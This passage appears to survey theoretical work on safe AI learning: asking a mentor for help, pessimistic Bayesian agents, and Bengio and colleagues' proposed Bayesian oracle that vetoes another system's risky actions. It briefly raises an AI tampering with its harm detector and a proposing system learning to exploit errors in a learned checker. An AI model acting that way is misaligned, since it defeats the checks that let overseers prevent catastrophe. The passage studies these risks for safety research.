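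Suppose L is 1, there are f = 10 million sections, and the learner asks 100,000 questions in a billion rounds. The learner never asks a question in at least 99% of the sections, and there it can only guess. It will choose the wrong action in about 495 million rounds, with an average risk of 1/(4f), or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, each time. These risks add up to about 12.4, so the learner avoids catastrophe with probability e⁻¹²·⁴, or about 4 in a million. The mentor knows which action is safe in every section and runs no risk.

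The number of sections must be much larger than the number of questions and much smaller than the number of rounds. The learner could ask about every section if there were too few. With as many sections as rounds, each wrong action would carry so little risk that even a learner that was wrong every time would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The proof sets the number of sections to the square root of (questions × rounds), which gives the 10 million sections in this example.

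The theorem holds even if the learner knows L and all the inputs in advance. It relies on a mentor whose behaviour can be arbitrarily complex, because the VC dimension of the possible mentor policies equals the number of sections.

### When asking works

Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class of limited complexity that the learner knows. In one version of the theorem, this class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are "smooth", meaning that no set of inputs is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution, for some fixed σ. The other version allows an adversary to choose every input exactly, but requires the class to have finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that such an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is perfect.

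The class of pressure thresholds, for example, has VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension. An adversary can keep choosing a pressure between the highest one known to be safe and the lowest one known to be dangerous, then declare the learner's answer wrong. Smooth inputs prevent this because they seldom fall in the gap between those two pressures once it is very narrow.

The algorithm has two parts:

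1. It gives every candidate policy a weight, draws one at random in proportion to the weights, and proposes that policy's action. In a random share of rounds, it asks the mentor instead and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. This is a version of a standard method called Hedge. If the class is infinite, the algorithm first replaces it with a finite list of policies that approximates it.
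2. Before taking a proposed action, it looks through a record of earlier inputs for which the mentor chose the same action. If none of them is similar enough to the current input, it asks the mentor.

The first part limits the number of mistakes, and the second limits how dangerous each one can be. Suppose each input is a single number, such as a pressure, L is 1 and there are a billion rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes about 1,000 mistakes. Each mistake is on an input that differs by at most a millionth from an input where the mentor chose the same action, so it carries a risk of at most 10⁻⁶. The total risk is therefore at most about 0.001. The learner asks about 32 million questions.

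### How long it takes

If n numbers describe each input, the regret shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows in proportion to T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table omits constant and logarithmic factors.

| Numbers per input (n) | Rounds needed for a regret of 0.001 | Questions in a million rounds | Questions in a billion rounds | Regret over a billion rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
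| 1 | 10⁹ | 100,000 | 32 million | 0.001 |
| 2 | 10¹⁵ | 250,000 | 130 million | 0.016 |
| 10 | 10⁶³ | 720,000 | 610 million | 0.37 |
| 100 | 10⁶⁰³ | 970,000 | 950 million | 0.90 |

The total risk can fall as the run length T grows. The algorithm uses a stricter test of similarity for longer runs, which makes each mistake less dangerous.

Even if only ten numbers were used to describe an engineering project, the assistant would ask its mentor about 610 million of the year's billion requests. Answering them at ten minutes each would keep about 51,000 engineers busy full time. The theorem would still give no useful guarantee for that year, because including the logarithm raises the regret bound from 0.37 to above 1.

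These figures are upper bounds, so the algorithm might do much better on real problems, particularly if the danger depends on only a few features of each request. But the bound grows in proportion to L, to 1/σ, and to the VC or Littlestone dimension, and any of these could be large.

Computation is another obstacle, because the algorithm updates a weight for every policy on its list. With ten numbers per input, a billion rounds and a VC dimension of only 10, the proof allows a list of up to about 10¹⁰² policies.

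Local generalization is also a demanding assumption for catastrophes. If a vessel is safe at 5 bar and certain to burst at 5.1, L must be at least 10 per bar. Plaut and colleagues show that in the extreme case, where any departure from the mentor's action causes a catastrophe, no algorithm can succeed without constantly asking for help, even with smooth inputs and finite VC dimension.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, respond with an example from medicine. If the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, a good measure of distance would place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The learner needs only this measure, not a full description of each input. But a measure that separates the two spots already contains information about where the danger begins, which is much of what the learner has to find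 out. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm relies on perfect distances, and compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

### Actions with lasting effects

In the 2024 model, regret compares the learner and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it doesn't account for the learner getting into situations the mentor would have avoided. For example, an assistant might approve an unsuitable foundation and then make excellent decisions about the rest of the building, even though the building is already bound to fail.

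The 2025 paper extends the method to environments where each action affects the next situation and some changes are irreversible. It compares the rewards the learner earns on its own path with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the mentor would have reached a state with a reward of 1 every round and the learner gets permanently stuck in one with a reward of 0, the gap between their total rewards grows by 1 in every remaining round.

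Plaut and colleagues prove the result in three steps. They start with an ordinary learner that sees the correct action after every round, and adapt it to see that action in only a random share of rounds. Then they add the similarity check, so that the learner asks about unfamiliar situations. Finally, they show that any learner with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Its total loss of reward is at most T + 1 times its bound on catastrophe regret, where catastrophe regret is now the sum of the learner's extra risks over all rounds. The last step works because a learner that rarely takes a riskier action than the mentor also rarely ends up in worse situations.

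The average loss per round and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). If ten numbers describe each situation, then over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner asks about 530,000 questions and could still lose about half of the maximum reward. Reducing the average loss to 0.001 takes 10⁶⁶ rounds. Plaut and colleagues describe these rates as barely better than asking every time, and the algorithm as not ready for practical use. They suggest that a record of the mentor's past decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the learner would no longer need to cover the whole space by asking.

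Their result still matters in principle. They know of no earlier proof that a learner can match its mentor and gradually stop asking for help when mistakes are irreversible and there are infinitely many possible situations.

### Answering only when the hypotheses agree

A learner can also keep a list of possible rules, act only when they agree, and otherwise ask for help. This doesn't require measuring similarity. In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced a framework called "knows what it knows", in which a learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", with a limit on how often it may abstain.

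Suppose one of K rules is correct and the mentor always answers truthfully. The learner acts when all the remaining rules agree and asks when they do not. Each answer eliminates at least one wrong rule, so the learner asks at most K − 1 questions and never makes a mistake. This guarantee holds even in the worst case, but it can require an enormous number of questions. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, K − 1 has almost five billion digits. Learning with catastrophes took at most 16 billion corrections for the same network, because the learner could make its mistakes in invented situations.

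Kosoy applies a similar test to environments with traps. The learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. It draws one at random, weighted by the hypotheses' current probabilities, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action itself only if the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it lets the mentor act. It permanently discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a set level, which creates a small risk of discarding the true one.

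If the mentor never enters a trap and has at least some fixed chance of taking the best action in every state, the learner approaches the best possible performance, even if the mentor seldom acts optimally. If H is roughly the number of future rounds that the learner cares about, its average loss shrinks in proportion to H^(−1/4) and the number of questions grows in proportion to H^(1/4). For a billion rounds, the two factors are about 0.006 and 180.

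Apart from logarithms, both bounds also grow in proportion to N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, and ignoring the remaining factors, the learner would need about 10²⁶ rounds to guarantee an average loss of 0.01. The result also covers only finite numbers of states and actions, whereas the assistant rarely sees the same request twice.

### Planning for the worst plausible hypothesis

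When the evidence is noisy, a learner can rarely completely rule out a hypothesis. A Bayesian learner instead gives each hypothesis a prior weight, then raises or lowers it as evidence arrives.

If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the probability that bad luck ever pushes its weight below δ × w is at most δ. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a stock whose price is 1 divided by the weight. On average the price never rises, so an investor cannot expect a profit. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever multiplying by 1/δ, an investor could expect a profit by waiting to sell at that point. A learner that takes every sufficiently plausible hypothesis seriously will therefore probably always include the true one, however many requests it handles.

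Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use this fact to design a pessimistic agent. The agent takes the most probable world models, in order, until they cover a share β of the total weight, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward across those models. It asks its mentor for help when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero, and sometimes when it estimates that the mentor could earn much more.

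They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event E that has not happened before. The agent's set of models includes a twin of the true model, which makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models fit the evidence equally well, so the twin keeps a fixed fraction c of the true model's weight. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always considers the twin. Any plan that immediately causes E then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent either chooses another plan or asks for help.

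The probability that the agent ever causes E on its own is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w).

If w is one in a million and c is one in 10,000, keeping this probability below 1% requires 1 − β to be less than 10⁻¹². The 1% limit covers the agent's whole lifetime, so it could satisfy the assistant's yearly tolerance without anyone measuring a rate per request.

The developers do not need to define E, so the agent needs no catastrophe detector. But a program in the agent's set of models must be able to recognise E. The guarantee also doesn't cover a kind of catastrophe that has already happened, such as a gas leak, or one that the mentor causes. The agent treats harmless new events the same as dangerous ones, so it may ask its mentor about every new kind of design. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking eventually falls to zero, but not how quickly.

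### Copying the mentor cautiously

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the same caution to a learner that copies its mentor instead of seeking reward. The learner considers several plausible models of the mentor and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the mentor. Suppose one model assigns 70% to opening the valve and 30% to closing it, while another assigns 50% to each. The learner then opens the valve 50% of the time, closes it 30%, and asks 20%.

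If the true model is among those the learner considers, the learner never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the mentor would. When we include the times the learner asks the mentor, the total probability of any action is at most twice the mentor's. So if the mentor's catastrophe rate is below 5 × 10⁻¹² and answers do not affect later requests, the combined rate is below 10⁻¹¹, apart from the small chance that the learner has dropped the true model.

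When actions affect later situations, the learner may reach states the mentor would never have reached, and the guarantee becomes much weaker. Cohen and colleagues prove that events that are very unlikely under the mentor remain unlikely under the learner, but their bound on the learner's probability shrinks extremely slowly as the mentor's probability shrinks. Suppose there are two actions, the true model has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000, and the learner has a 1% chance of ever dropping that model. The bound then guarantees at most a further 1% chance of a particular disaster in a billion rounds only if the mentor's probability of that disaster is below about e to the power of −17 trillion.

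Cohen and colleagues also tried the learner on a toy task, choosing restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. The learner had about half a million possible models of the mentor, and a client would quit if the choices clearly did not match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked an average of about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. Only about 12,000 steps in each run called for a restaurant, so the learner asked on about 4% of those steps.

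The theorem bounds the sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking for help. If all the models started with equal weight, the bound for this task would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the actual sum was at most about 487. In practice, the learner can therefore ask for help far less than the bound allows, at least when the true model is on the list.

### A Bayesian check on another system

Bengio and colleagues propose using a Bayesian learner to check the actions of another system, such as the assistant. The checker, which they call an oracle, estimates how likely an action is to cause harm under each of many theories of the world. It rejects the action if this probability exceeds a set limit under any sufficiently plausible theory.

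They prove two versions of the guarantee. In the first, the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the checker can rely on the single theory with the highest product of weight and predicted probability of harm, because the true probability of harm will be no higher than this theory predicts. The theorem does not specify how much data is needed. The second version allows the data to change over time and holds from the start with probability at least 1 − δ, but the checker has to consider every theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all theories with more weight, where α must be less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory.

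In an experiment, an agent chose among ten slot machines for up to 25 rounds, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, so a 99% guarantee would require α below about 10⁻⁵. When α was close to zero, the checker rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward, and explosions were frequent when α was close to 1.

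The assistant would need an even stricter checker. With a limit of 10⁻¹¹ on each action, the checker could block an action because one far-fetched theory that was still plausible enough to count predicted a risk of 10⁻¹⁰. Bengio and colleagues regard excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could show which actions are harmless.

Their method also partly addresses the problem of faulty catastrophe detectors. One theory might define harm as actual harm, while another defines it as harm that the detector records. Both theories make the same predictions while the detector works, so the checker keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the detector as harm, the checker can block the first attempt.

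### Finding a prior that contains the truth

All these Bayesian guarantees require the true hypothesis to have a positive prior weight, but they differ in what that hypothesis has to describe.

| Method | What the prior must contain | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | The true environment and mentor, on a finite list | Tracking every hypothesis and finding the best plan under each |
| Cohen and Hutter | The true environment and the mentor's policy | Planning against every plausible model of the world |
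| Cohen, Hutter and Nanda | The mentor's policy | Tracking every possible policy |
| Bengio and colleagues | The true theory of the data and of harm | Finding the most pessimistic plausible theory for each action |

One solution is to include every program that could describe the world and give longer programs less weight. This makes it much more plausible that the truth is included, but nobody can do the calculations. The truth can also have an extremely small prior weight. If each extra bit halves the weight and the shortest accurate description of the mentor takes a million bits, its weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰. The learner would then have to take an enormous number of wrong hypotheses seriously.

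The learner could first watch the mentor, which would expose wrong hypotheses and so raise the weight of the true one. But Cohen and colleagues point out that this can be slow if each wrong hypothesis fails at a different time. As with hidden triggers, ordinary observation may never distinguish between hypotheses that differ only in rare dangerous situations.

A short list of theories makes the calculations possible, but the true theory is probably not on it. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the weight then moves to the listed theories closest to the truth. A theory can be the closest because it predicts ordinary requests well and still be wrong about the one request in 100 billion that leads to catastrophe.

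Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to approximate the Bayesian calculations. They acknowledge that these networks would make errors, and that the system proposing the actions might learn to exploit those errors. The operators would then have to establish how often the checker, itself a learned model, wrongly approves a catastrophic action.
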